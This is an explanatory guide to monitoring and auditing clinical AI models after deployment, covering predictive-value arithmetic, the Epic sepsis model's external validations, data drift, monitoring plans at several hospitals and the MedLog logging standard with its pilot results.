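# Auditing AI models after deployment in medicine and other high-stakes professions

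## Why an AI tool that passed its tests can fail in use

Developers usually test AI models on past records before release, and a hospital, law firm or bank then applies them to new cases. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026), a guide for clinicians, cites an analysis which found that most of the AI devices the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared were authorised on the basis of retrospective studies at a single site. Such a study shows how a model performed with one hospital's patients, equipment and working habits. The model may not perform as well at another hospital, where all of these differ, or at the same hospital a few years later, when they will have changed.

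A deployed model is an AI model whose outputs are used in real work, together with the software and settings around it. One common kind, the risk score, gives each patient a number based on vital signs, laboratory results and other entries in the electronic health record, and alerts a nurse or doctor when the number passes a threshold. An image reader might mark suspected bleeding on a head scan so that a radiologist looks at that scan sooner. The newest tools use language models. The main example is the AI scribe, which drafts the clinical note from a recorded consultation. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) analysed a national survey from 2025 and found that 70% of hospitals used AI to predict risks for inpatients, 55% to help interpret images and 73% to draft notes.

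Risk scores and image readers are forms of clinical decision support, software that gives clinicians patient-specific information, alerts or recommendations. Auditors can count their errors, at least in principle, because the patient either had the condition or did not. An AI scribe may leave out a symptom or add a drug that nobody mentioned, and counting these errors requires other methods.

Monitoring means repeatedly measuring a deployed model against set limits. A radiology department might calculate each month what share of flagged scans actually showed bleeding, and investigate if the share drops below a preset figure. An audit is a bounded examination of the model against stated criteria, ending in findings and a decision. The same department might ask radiologists to reread a sample of last year's scans without seeing the tool's output, compare the results for each scanner and age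 group, and decide whether to keep the tool, change its settings or switch it off. A monthly figure below the limit is one reason to start an audit.

### The basic measures

A hypothetical AI image reader processes 10,000 scans a month, of which 200 (2%) show the condition. Its sensitivity, the share of scans with the condition that it flags, is 90%, so it flags 180 of them and misses 20. Its specificity, the share of scans without the condition that it leaves unflagged, is 95%, so it wrongly flags 490 of the other 9,800. Radiologists therefore see 670 flagged scans, of which 180 show the condition. The tool's positive predictive value, the share of flagged scans that show the condition, is 27%.

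Now suppose the condition becomes half as common and nothing in the model changes.

| Per 10,000 scans | 2% have the condition | 1% have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Cases found | 180 | 90 |
| Cases missed | 20 | 10 |
| False alarms | 490 | 495 |
| Positive predictive value | 27% | 15% |

The general rule is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × frequency) ÷ [sensitivity × frequency + (1 − specificity) × (1 − frequency)]

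When a condition is rare, false alarms can outnumber true ones. A vendor can therefore report sensitivity and specificity accurately, and a hospital can still find that most alerts are wrong, if sick patients made up a larger share of the test set than of the hospital's caseload. Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. The tool above classifies 94.9% of scans correctly when 2% of them show the condition, while a tool that never flagged anything would score 98%.

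Staff also notice false alarms more easily than missed cases. The 490 false alarms appear on someone's screen, but the 20 missed cases are among 9,330 unflagged scans, and a department learns of them only if it looks for them or the patients come back. To count either kind of error, the department needs a reference label for each case, which is the best available answer against which to judge the model's output.

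Two other measures, AUROC and calibration, evaluate the scores used to generate the flags. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a model scores a random case with the condition above a random case without it; 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect ranking. It doesn't depend on the alert threshold or on how common the condition is, so in the example it would have stayed the same while the positive predictive value nearly halved. Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If the tool had given each flagged scan a 27% chance of the condition, that estimate would have been well calibrated at first and much too high afterwards. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026), a review of studies that followed clinical models past the development stage, describes a case in which calibration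 deteriorated while the model's ranking of patients held fairly steady.

### The Epic sepsis model

Some models fall short from the first day of use because the test they passed was easier than the task on the ward. The best-known example is a risk score for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that is hard to recognise while it develops and kills more patients the longer treatment is delayed. Epic Systems, the leading US vendor of electronic health records, released the score in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

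Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the score on 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, from December 2018 to October 2019. Of these, 2,552 involved sepsis. At the alert threshold they examined, the model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, giving it a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis, 7% of the total, whose doctors had not given them timely antibiotics. In the other sepsis cases, the model either missed the sepsis or flagged patients whom staff were already treating in time.

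The Michigan researchers measured an AUROC of 0.63 for Epic's sepsis model, while Epic's own information sheet gave 0.76 to 0.83. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap in Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had taken its reference labels from billing codes, which hospitals assign inconsistently. It had also dated the onset of sepsis from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. A model can do well on that test by detecting cases that doctors have already recognised. The Michigan team discarded scores from after clinicians had intervened, which removed much of the model's apparent accuracy. The two sides differed over what counts as sepsis and when it starts; Singh did not accuse Epic of miscalculating.

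An AUROC of 0.63 is easy to misread as a detection rate. *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, a summary from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), which funded the research, reports it as "63% effective at detecting sepsis early", but the model detected about half that share of sepsis cases.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that external validations of the first version of the Epic sepsis model produced AUROCs from 0.47, worse than chance, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises a comparison across hospitals, in which the model performed worse where there was more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses at once, although these are the patients hospitals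 would most want to be warned about.

Epic released a second version in 2022, replacing the regression formula with a set of decision trees that each hospital can tune on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 encounters at four US health systems just after it went live. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. With the threshold at each site set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis (the positive predictive value), up from 7% to 14%. The new version is clearly better, but most of the patients it flags still do not have sepsis. When alerts are counted instead of patients, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case that begins within 12 hours.

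The score that gave 60% sensitivity was 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital cannot adopt another hospital's threshold. All four sites had tuned the model locally, so the results don't show how the untuned product performs, and the researchers did not measure whether fewer patients died. An Epic spokesperson told the trade journalist Anuja Vaidya in 2026 that the company already advises customers to validate and customise such models locally. Yet in August 2025, four years after the Michigan results, more than 100 organisations were still running the old version by Epic's count, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new one.

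### Three kinds of drift

A model can also work well at first and then get worse because of drift. Drift is a change over time in what the model reads (x), in how common the condition is, or in the relation between x and the true outcome (y). *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard definitions.

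- Covariate shift: the distribution of x changes, while the chance of y for a given x stays the same. A hospital starts to admit older patients, or replaces its scanners. El Arab and colleagues cite a radiology study by Rohren and colleagues in which false alarms varied with the make of scanner and with image artefacts, so a purchasing decision may be enough to alter a tool's error rate.
- Label shift: the frequency of y changes, while patients who have the condition look as they did before. Influenza does this every winter. The halved frequency in the worked case is also label shift.
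- Concept drift: the chance of y for a given x changes, while the distribution of x stays the same. New guidelines and new clinical habits are typical causes. The first Epic model used antibiotics as a predictor; if doctors began to prescribe them more often as a precaution, and less often on firm suspicion, the same entry in the record would say less about sepsis.

A hospital that monitors only a model's inputs will not notice pure concept drift, in which the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes but the inputs still look normal. Detecting it requires outcome data, which arrive late and cost money to establish, and statistical tests for drift have to work despite that delay and expense.

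Different kinds of change usually occur together. One study in the review by El Arab and colleagues traced a model's decline to simultaneous shifts in the event rate, the mix of patients and the link between predictors and outcomes. Another attributed harmful shifts to changes in laboratory assays, admission sources and age distribution, and to the COVID-19 period. In a third, the data drifted in clinically meaningful ways with no obvious fall in average performance. In such a case, the drift may not have harmed the model's performance, or the average may hide a decline for one group of patients.

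Performance does not always decline. In a study included in the same review, Schinkel and colleagues monitored a model in real time and found that its performance stayed stable as the clinical context changed.

### Failures that are not drift

A deployed model can fail even if patients and diseases stay the same, because the software around it may change. An update can alter the scores, and a threshold that suited one version may produce far too many alerts or too few in the next. One of the monitoring programmes that El Arab and colleagues reviewed included a comparison between software versions.

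An AI tool can fail in use because its data feed breaks. If a laboratory renames a test, a risk score may receive an empty field instead of a result and keep calculating. In radiology, routing rules determine which scans go to the AI tool, and Cook and colleagues, in another study from the review, recorded routing failures as well as errors by the algorithm itself. A scan that never reaches the tool has the same effect on the patient as a miss, but it will not be counted in a sensitivity figure calculated only from the scans the tool processed.

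People may also use a model outside its intended purpose, or in conditions where it cannot work. Epic advises against relying on its second sepsis model during a patient's first hour unless a complete blood count is available. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who already had sepsis by then and had no blood count from their 2026 analysis. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, and the published AUROCs do not cover them.

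Staff behaviour also changes, partly in response to the model. Some users develop automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when it is wrong. Rohren and colleagues documented one probable instance. Other users start dismissing the model's alerts after repeated false alarms.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, point out that clinicians act on a prediction to prevent the outcome, which changes the record later used to judge the model. Suppose a score flags 200 patients, of whom 100 would deteriorate without treatment, and staff save 60 of them. The record shows 40 correct alarms out of 200, so the positive predictive value appears to be 20%, although it would have been 50% without treatment. It appears even lower if staff save more patients. A model retrained on this record would learn to rate patients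 who need treatment as safe. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) similarly complains that few developers of such models account for these treatment effects.

Alerts can also make a model look more accurate than it is. The 2026 sepsis study counted a patient as infected only if a clinician had ordered a culture and antibiotics. An alert may prompt those orders, and so help create the label used to judge whether the alert was correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this problem and offer a partial check, reporting that the recorded rate of sepsis did not change when the new model went live.

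### How common monitoring is

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports results from the American Hospital Association's 2024 survey. Among hospitals that used predictive AI, 79% said they evaluated or monitored at least some models after deployment, and 58% said they did so for all or most of them. Hardly any reported doing neither, but 18% answered "don't know", even though the respondent was meant to be the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology.

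These are self-reports from the 51% of hospitals that replied. The question combined evaluation and monitoring, so a single check in the first month could count as much as a monthly review with fixed limits. The answers also do not show how well hospitals did either one. The 2023 survey did not include this question, so the results cannot show a trend.

The 2024 answers appear to be the latest national data on monitoring, because the 2025 figures that Richwine and colleagues published in October 2026 cover only adoption. The 2024 answers concern only predictive AI, and AI scribes have spread since then. The nearest substitute is a 2025 survey of 233 US health systems, reported in Becker's Hospital Review's *AI adoption is outpacing health system governance*. It found that 88% used AI and 17% had both a mature governance structure and a fully formed AI strategy. These figures describe organisation,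 and a hospital can have governance committees without measuring how its AI tools perform.

Other sources suggest less monitoring than the 79% figure does. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found a post-deployment surveillance plan for only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the FDA. *From Algorithm to Bedside* states that most deployed clinical AI tools are never systematically re-evaluated. These claims are compatible with the 79% if much of what hospitals call monitoring is occasional and informal, which seems the most likely explanation.

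El Arab and colleagues searched four databases up to the end of February 2026 and found 1,214 records. Eighteen studies met their criteria, but only a few of these followed a model in live use, mainly in radiology and in high-income countries. The others were trials run before activation, work on methods, or studies of governance. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026), an earlier review with the same first three authors, covered 25 existing reviews. Those reviews consistently recommended monitoring after deployment, but offered few agreed thresholds for action and little evidence from mature systems in routine care. Their agreement is weaker support than it sounds, since many may draw on the same underlying papers. Live evidence may also be somewhat less scarce than it appears, because the search for live studies left out vendors' documents and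 hospitals' internal reports, and a hospital that monitors its models carefully has no particular reason to publish the results.

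## Deciding what to measure, who reviews it and what triggers action

Hospitals that monitor informally tend to check a tool once, some time after launch, and compare the result with the published figures. In interviews for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, a physician-scientist at a large academic health system described this as current practice. A chief medical informatics officer recalled monitoring nothing about five years earlier, then settling on one check a year because that was better than nothing.

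A monitoring plan lists the measures, the dates for reviewing them, the limits, the person who must act when a result crosses a limit, and what that person must do. The hospital should write the plan before launch, because once a tool is in daily use, staff who like it can usually find an explanation for a month of poor results.

### Listing the models and ranking them by harm

The plan starts with a list of every model in use, including those that came with other software, as the Epic sepsis score did. Since October 2024, UK law has required healthcare providers to keep part of this list, an inventory of software that helps interpret images made with ionising radiation, such as X-rays and CT scans. In *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices*, the Royal College of Radiologists (2026) gives the required entries: the company, the brand name, the current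 version, the year of first installation and the year the current version went into use. The college suggests listing a department's other AI devices too.

Next, the hospital ranks the models by the harm a wrong output could do. *AI Monitoring*, a post from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, reports that many organisations are starting to sort their tools into risk tiers and review the higher tiers more often. A model that influences the treatment of acutely ill patients needs far closer attention than one that helps schedule appointments. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for hospitals, also recommends checking systems more often if they change often.

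The rank should depend on how staff use the output as well as on the algorithm. A patient whose disease the model misses waits longer for a radiologist to read the scan if the model only sets the reading order, but may be sent home undiagnosed if the model decides which scans nobody needs to read.

### Measuring a baseline in silent mode

The hospital needs a baseline from its own patients and equipment before it can set limits. It can measure one in silent mode, running the model on live cases without showing its output to the clinicians treating the patients. In *DEPLOYR*, Corbin, Maclay and colleagues (2023) did this with twelve models at Stanford Health Care in January and February 2023. Whenever a clinician signed an order for certain blood tests, the models predicted whether the results would be abnormal.

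All twelve models had a lower AUROC on live cases than on past records. The smallest drop was 0.01, for calcium, and the largest was 0.08, for sodium (from 0.79 to 0.71). Corbin and colleagues suggest three possible causes: drift, data that seemed available at the moment of prediction but were not, and imperfect matching between the research database and the live record. They advise hospitals to base the final launch decision on the silent results.

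Silent mode also avoids the feedback problems that Ansari and colleagues describe, because nobody acts on the output. Once staff start acting on it, the hospital may never be able to measure the model as cleanly again.

The silent period has to be long enough to give a usable estimate. The image reader in the worked example processes 200 scans with the condition in a month. With 200 cases, an estimate of 90% sensitivity has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. Three months of data, with 600 cases, reduce the margin to about 2.4 points.

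### Stanford's three kinds of monitoring

*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes the framework that Stanford Health Care now uses for both predictive and generative AI. The framework divides monitoring into three parts, and each monitoring plan states what to measure, when to review it, who must act and how to follow up.

- System integrity: does the software run? Staff track uptime and errors, and look for unintended effects when the hospital changes the surrounding IT systems.
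- Performance: are the outputs still accurate as clinical practice, and therefore the input data, change?
- Impact: do clinicians and patients still benefit?

*Enterprise AI Analysis*, the consultancy OwnYourAI's summary of the Stanford paper, reports that engineers are responsible for the first part, data scientists and informaticists for the second, and business analysts and the department that owns the tool for the third.

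Integrity checks catch the cases that a model never processed. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) describes three models that analyse videos of the heart's arteries at the Montreal Heart Institute. Over about six weeks, 92 of 607 jobs failed, all because the imaging study contained no diagnostic images of the type the model needed. The platform shows staff a reason for each failure, so they can tell a scan that the model could not read from one in which it found nothing.

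Stanford had written plans for 12 deployed systems, according to OwnYourAI, and in at least two cases a review changed what the hospital did. One system uses a language model to identify inpatients who might benefit from hospice care. Clinicians respond to its suggestions with replies such as "Reach out to team" or "Not relevant". Stanford adjusts or retires the tool if "Not relevant" replies exceed a set limit, according to Censinet's *How to Monitor AI Model Performance in Healthcare*. After a pilot, Stanford reviewed all three kinds of measure and expanded the tool's use.

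The other case was a model that identifies patients likely to have peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that usually affects the legs. The impact review found that some steps in the process were missing their targets. A hospital that measured only the model's accuracy would have had no reason to check those steps. After Stanford changed the workflow, more of these patients were examined for the disease.

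A third plan covers a model that predicts which laboratory tests are unnecessary. Stanford tracks how often clinicians accept or override the model's alerts and collects their comments, to see whether the model reduces testing without frustrating them.

OwnYourAI and Censinet both sell related services, and neither gives numbers for these results. Their accounts show that reviews led to decisions, but not how much patients benefited.

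OwnYourAI also reports that Stanford considers retraining or retiring a model when a measure falls outside an acceptance band of 75% to 125%. The band is probably relative to the expected value. If so, the image reader's positive predictive value could fall from 27% to about 20% before anyone had to act, which is reasonable. Sensitivity needs a tighter limit, because it could fall from 90% to 67.5%, and the model would then miss 65 cases a month instead of 20.

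### Choosing the measures

A model can score well on a familiar measure and still have the problem that matters most to staff. IHI describes a model that predicted which heart failure patients would return to hospital. Its AUROC passed the usual standard, but the oversight committee asked about the accuracy of its high-risk flags and learned that most were wrong.

The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) chooses measures by consensus. UCSF's *IMPACC Monitoring* describes the process, which the health system piloted on its AI scribes. Staff first collected measures from published studies. A panel of clinicians, data scientists, informaticists, researchers and AI officers then rated each one from 1 to 9 for importance and for feasibility, and could propose others. Measures that scored at least 7 for importance and 5 for feasibility went forward. Smaller groups worked out which cases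 to sample, where to get the data and how to analyse it, and the full panel approved the final set.

This method quickly produces a list the hospital can use, and it involves the people who will do the work. Its weakness is the feasibility cut-off. A measure rated 9 for importance and 4 for feasibility is dropped, yet the most serious errors may be among the hardest to count. An AI scribe's omission of a symptom the patient mentioned could be one such error, because someone has to compare the note with the recording to find it. A hospital using this method should keep a list of the important measures it rejected and cover them in occasional audits.

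User ratings are easy to collect, but they can't replace measurements of accuracy. At the Montreal Heart Institute, clinicians rated 14.9% of the reports the models returned over 13 weeks, and 78.1% of the 638 ratings were positive. Kadoury and colleagues warn that clinicians look more often at flagged cases and at cases where they disagree with the model, so the approval rate is a biased estimate of accuracy. The negative ratings were still informative, since 41 of the 140 reported a missed finding that mattered clinically.

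### Dashboards for many models

A hospital with dozens of models needs to see the results in one place. Vanderbilt University Medical Center designed the Vanderbilt Algorithmovigilance Monitoring and Operations System (VAMOS) for this purpose. *Human-centered design of an artificial intelligence monitoring system* (Salwei, Davis and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team held nine design sessions with clinicians, leaders and technical staff, built a working version and then interviewed eight people about it. VAMOS combines an overview of all models with expandable summaries and a page for each model. El Arab and colleagues note that it covers performance, process, outcomes and fairness, and includes a way to consult others about a problem.

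Salwei and colleagues found it hard to support teams spread across a health system, where the person who notices a decline in a model's performance may not work with the person who can fix it. They studied the design of VAMOS and did not test whether it helps staff catch failures sooner.

VAMOS is one hospital's system for monitoring its own models, while the Federated AI Monitoring Service (FAMOS), from the British company Newton's Tree, monitors tools from several vendors. Leeds Teaching Hospitals piloted FAMOS with products from companies including Annalise.ai and Qure.ai. It tracks the data going into each tool, the outputs and how staff use them, according to *Newton's Tree's Federated AI Monitoring Service (FAMOS)*, a page on the UK government's website. A clinician can view every product in one hospital, and a vendor can view one product across all hospitals.

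Newton's Tree's *Insights from the FAMOS deployment at Leeds* reports that metrics appeared within 20 seconds of each AI output. This speed helps in detecting broken feeds and poor images, and the pilot did reveal patterns of imaging artefacts, but speed does not help establish whether an output was right. At Leeds, that depended on radiologists reviewing cases at intervals.

The pilot also found more automation bias at one site than elsewhere. The government page lists rising agreement between clinicians and the AI as a possible sign of such bias, but agreement also rises when a tool improves or the cases get easier, so reviewers have to check whether clinicians are agreeing with wrong outputs. The company's chief executive wrote the account of the Leeds pilot, and it contains no figures on errors found or harm prevented.

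### A plan for the 10,000-scan tool

The plan below is for the image reader in the worked example. It assumes radiologists read every scan and the tool only moves flagged scans to the front of the queue. The baseline comes from three months in silent mode, when the tool had a sensitivity of 90% and a positive predictive value of 27%, and flagged 6.7% of scans. A named radiologist is responsible for the whole plan and reports to the clinical director. All limits are illustrative, and a real hospital would have to set its own.

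| Measure | Review | Illustrative limit | Who acts | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *System integrity* | | | | |
| Eligible scans that return a result | Daily | Below 98% | Imaging IT lead | Repair the feed; tell radiologists which scans the tool did not process |
| Software version and scanners | At each change | Any change | Imaging IT lead | Test the tool on stored scans, or in silent mode, before showing its output |
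| *Performance* | | | | |
| Share of scans flagged | Weekly | Below 5.5% or above 8% | Data scientist | Check inputs, scanners and patient mix |
| Sensitivity, last three months | Monthly | Below 87% | Responsible radiologist | Review every missed case within a week; take the findings to the AI committee |
| Sensitivity, last month | Monthly | Below 80% | Responsible radiologist | Hide the output the same day and investigate |
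| Positive predictive value | Monthly | Below 20% | Data scientist | Check whether the condition has become rarer before changing the threshold |
| Sensitivity by scanner and age group | Quarterly | 10 points below the overall figure | Responsible radiologist | Audit that group's scans; stop using the tool for the group if the gap is real |
| *Impact* | | | | |
| Time from scan to report for patients with the condition | Quarterly | Less than 10 minutes shorter than before launch | Clinical director | Change the workflow; retire the tool if the next two reviews show no gain |

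The limits for sensitivity allow for chance. With 600 cases, a tool that still has 90% sensitivity will usually score between about 87.6% and 92.4%, so a result below 87% deserves attention. Control charts are a more careful way to make this check, because they plot each result against the range expected from normal variation. The 10-point limit for subgroups follows *Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI*, which gives a difference in accuracy of more than 10% between groups as an example trigger. In a group with only 20 cases, chance alone could easily produce a gap of that size.

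The responsible radiologist must be able to hide the output without waiting for a committee. Hospitals can also act in stages. On the PACS-AI platform, a model that breaches a fairness limit goes back to silent mode for revalidation, and if that does not solve the problem, the hospital returns to an earlier version. All of these steps require the software to save the version, time and result for each scan.

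### Cost, staffing and small hospitals

Monitoring costs more than many hospitals planned for. In August 2026, Mayo Clinic's chief AI officer said that maintaining clinical AI was proving far more expensive than expected (Diaz, 2026, *Mayo AI chief*). In *Scientific American*, Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, raised concerns about the staff and computing needed to keep models working. He asked whether AI would be viable if it raised the cost of care by a hypothetical 20%.

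In the plan above, radiologists would spend a little over three hours a month rereading about 20 missed scans, at ten minutes each. Building the data feeds, matching outputs to reports and investigating alarms take longer and require staff who are hard for hospitals to hire. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* reports that UW Health in Wisconsin holds a weekly review, and warns that managers who treat such work as general IT overhead may not notice that it displaces other services. Hospitals should therefore include monitoring in the cost of a tool before they buy it.

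Small hospitals also have too few cases to measure sensitivity precisely. One that scans 500 patients a month would see about 10 with the condition, or 120 in a year. Even after a year, a sensitivity estimate of 90% would have a margin of error of more than 5 percentage points either way, so the hospital could take many months to recognise a serious decline.

The Paragon Health Institute, a US think tank, proposes two cheaper methods: rerunning devices periodically on existing test data, and pooling results from many health systems in registries. Rerunning detects changes in the software but not in patients or scanners, because the test cases stay the same. Pooling provides enough cases to detect a fault common to many sites, though it can hide a problem at one of them. A small hospital could use both methods, while its own staff check daily that the tool is running and review every known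 miss. If it cannot do even these checks for a high-risk tool, it should not deploy it.

### Should the vendor or the hospital monitor?

The vendor knows how the model works, decides when to update it and can repair it. It may also see results from hundreds of hospitals, and one vendor team costs less than a separate team at each hospital. The Royal College of Radiologists says manufacturers have a legal duty to monitor their medical devices after sale. Hospitals that buy finished products often have no effective way to monitor them, according to Stanford HAI's *Making AI Work for Health Care*.

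The main argument for having the hospital do the review is that it has records of what happened to patients, and its managers can find out whether staff read or ignore the alerts. A vendor also has a commercial interest in favourable results and in the reference labels it chose. The Michigan team's outside check revealed the problem with Epic's first sepsis score.

Neither the developer nor the hospital can do the whole job, and without an agreement each may assume that the other is doing it. Newton's Tree reports confusion over whether vendors, clinicians or IT teams are responsible. A practical answer is to assign each measure separately. The template in the *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) has a space beside each measure for how often to check it, whether the developer or the hospital should check it, and when to notify the other. *Governing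 medical AI under the EU AI Act* recommends dividing these responsibilities through procurement and governance arrangements.

For the image reader, the vendor could report processing times, failure rates and comparisons with other hospitals, while the hospital measures accuracy, use and benefit to patients. The contract should require the vendor to notify the hospital of every update, give it access to the tool's scores and version numbers, and let it test a new version on its own past cases before that version goes live. The hospital has the most bargaining power over these terms before it signs.

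## Recording each use of the model

The monitoring plan for the image reader works only if the hospital can look up, months later, which version processed a scan and what result it returned. Electronic health records already log a lot of activity, but for a different purpose.

### Why ordinary health-record logs are not enough

A health record's audit log tracks who viewed or changed a patient's record, what they did and when, as *Opportunities to use electronic health record audit logs to improve cancer care* explains. Hospitals have mainly used these logs to investigate security breaches. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the US agency that certifies health-record software, requires the log to be detailed enough to reconstruct the sequence of changes to a patient's chart, according to its *Auditable events and tamper resistance*. The software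 must also be unable to overwrite or delete the entries.

Suppose a risk score raises an alert at 14:05 for a patient who later deteriorates. The audit log can show that a doctor opened the chart at 14:11 and ordered a blood test at 14:20, but it does not show which laboratory values the model received or which version calculated the score. Some record systems save the score, but an auditor who has only the score cannot tell whether an error came from the model or its data feed.

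Rerunning the model on the chart may not settle the question either, because staff may have corrected entries and late results may have arrived since the alert. Amroze and colleagues (2019), in *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs*, studied what doctors did after opening an alert and found it difficult to recover the record as it stood earlier. Audit logs also miss whatever happens outside the record, such as a bedside conversation. Rule, Melnick and Apathy (2023), in *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records*, found that this was among the most common limitations in the studies they reviewed.

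### MedLog's nine fields

*A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes MedLog, a standard format with one record for each time a person or program calls a model. The idea comes from syslog, the protocol that computers and network devices use to report events to a central server. The table shows what MedLog would store for a hypothetical alert from an intensive care model that predicts circulatory failure.

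| Field | Contents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Header | Event number, times, server, MedLog version | Event 4817; data retrieved 14:04, model called 14:05 |
| Model instance | Model, version and links to its documentation | Circulatory failure model, version 2.3 |
| User identity | The program that called the model, and any person behind it | Scheduled job that runs every five minutes |
| Target identity | The patient or claim that the output concerns | Patient 20931 |
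| Inputs | The data, or a pointer to them | Blood pressure from 14:03; lactate result from 04:40 |
| Internal artifacts (optional) | Intermediate results, such as confidence estimates or retrieved documents | The inputs that contributed most to the score |
| Outputs | What the model returned for people to see | Risk 0.71; alert sent to the doctor |
| Outcomes | Later actions and events | New lactate test at 14:20; circulatory failure at 17:50 |
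| User feedback | Ratings and comments | "Useful, I had not seen the trend" |

The software builds this record in stages. When the scheduled job calls the model, it sends a first message containing the header, model, user, target and inputs. A second message adds the score once the model returns it. Over the next hours, further messages that refer back to the original event add the blood test, the circulatory failure and the doctor's comment. Zitnik Lab's *MedLog API Specification*, an early technical description, makes every message a write-once entry, so later information adds to the record without replacing anything. A shared run number connects the calls that belong to one task, for example when a language model searches a patient's notes before answering a question about them.

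The first message goes out before the model produces any output, so a crash leaves a record with inputs and no output. A scan that the routing rules never send to the model leaves no record. To find those scans, the hospital has to compare the log with its list of eligible scans.

Noori and colleagues recommend sending the log messages separately from the alert, so that slow logging cannot delay the alert. A clinic with little infrastructure can start by recording only the header, model and output fields, and can store the records on a local device until it has a connection.

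### What four pilots found

Zitnik Lab's *MedLog* (2026), a notice from the Harvard laboratory behind the protocol, announced results from four pilots in June 2026.

| Place | Task of the model | Days | Patients | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bern, Switzerland | Warn of organ failure in intensive care | 114 | 212 | 223,840 |
| Ho Chi Minh City, Vietnam | Predict worsening tetanus | 289 | 15 | 3,406 |
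| San Diego, US | Answer questions for sepsis quality reports | 89 | 60 | 3,766 |
| New York, US | Predict missed appointments | 244 | 791,319 | 2,914,264 |

In Bern, a model called BEACON recalculates the risk of circulatory and respiratory failure every five minutes. Doctors reported frequent alarms just after admission, so the researchers checked the log and found that 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour. Judging by the number of records, patients were monitored for about 88 hours on average, so the first hour made up only about 1% of monitoring time.

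Early alarms were about as common in patients who remained stable as in those who later developed organ failure, and doctors are usually at the bedside then. The unit therefore stopped sending doctors BEACON's alerts during the first hour. Part of the pattern may come from the alarm rules, which silence repeated alarms for longer and longer while a patient's risk stays high. A patient who arrives very ill would then set off most of their alarms early. Noori and colleagues do not report how patients fared after the change. A hospital that suppresses alerts should keep logging them so it can check whether any would have mattered.

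The Bern log also revealed a fault in how the model handled old lactate results, which was invisible at the bedside. Doctors measure lactate in the blood to detect failing circulation. Among patients who would develop circulatory failure within eight hours, the average risk score was 0.18 when the last lactate result was less than two hours old, but 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old.

The score probably falls as data ages because doctors order more tests when they are worried, so a long gap in the training data usually meant a stable patient. A falling score could therefore reassure staff when only the age of the data had changed. An earlier study of past records found this effect to be minor, but it excluded the times when lactate or blood pressure measurements were missing, which is when results go stale. Patients who go a day without a lactate test probably differ in other ways from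 those tested every two hours, so stale data may not account for the whole drop. Still, all of these patients were about to deteriorate, and a score of 0.01 gave no warning.

At Mount Sinai in New York, staff use an Epic model's predictions of missed appointments to decide whom to call and when to overbook. The model's AUROC over eight months was 0.646. Researchers matched the log to the National Weather Service's archive and found that the rate of missed appointments rose by an average of 5.5 percentage points during severe weather. In that weather, the model's AUROC fell by up to 0.084, to about 0.56, little better than chance. Storms and heat waves affect too few days to change an eight-month average much, so a hospital that checked only the average would probably not notice the drop.

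The New York log also contained the time and department of each appointment. For evening appointments, the model predicted that 31.7% of patients would not come, but 58.5% did not come. Only 0.07% of the records were for evening appointments, and 42.2% of these were women's health visits, compared with 5.9% of appointments at other times. The model had therefore probably seen few similar cases in training.

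The pilot in Vietnam tested a model that analyzes pulse data from a wearable sensor. Alerts remained frequent while patients were recovering, perhaps because the training data contained few recordings from recovery. The system created a record only when the predicted probability passed 50%, so the log contains only predictions that triggered alerts. A hospital has to log every prediction, including those that don't trigger an alert, to count the cases the model missed.

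### Why agreement is not accuracy

The hospital in San Diego used Llama 3.1, a small language model from Meta, to answer questions about patients' notes for a mandatory report on sepsis care. The model answered each question seven times, and the software took the majority answer. On average, 95.4% of the pairs of answers to the same question agreed. If six answers are "yes" and one is "no", for example, 15 of the 21 pairs agree, or 71%.

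This figure measures only how often the model's answers agree with each other, so it cannot reveal an error that the model makes every time. If a note says that doctors considered sepsis and ruled it out, the model might report sepsis all seven times, and agreement would be 100% even though every answer was wrong.

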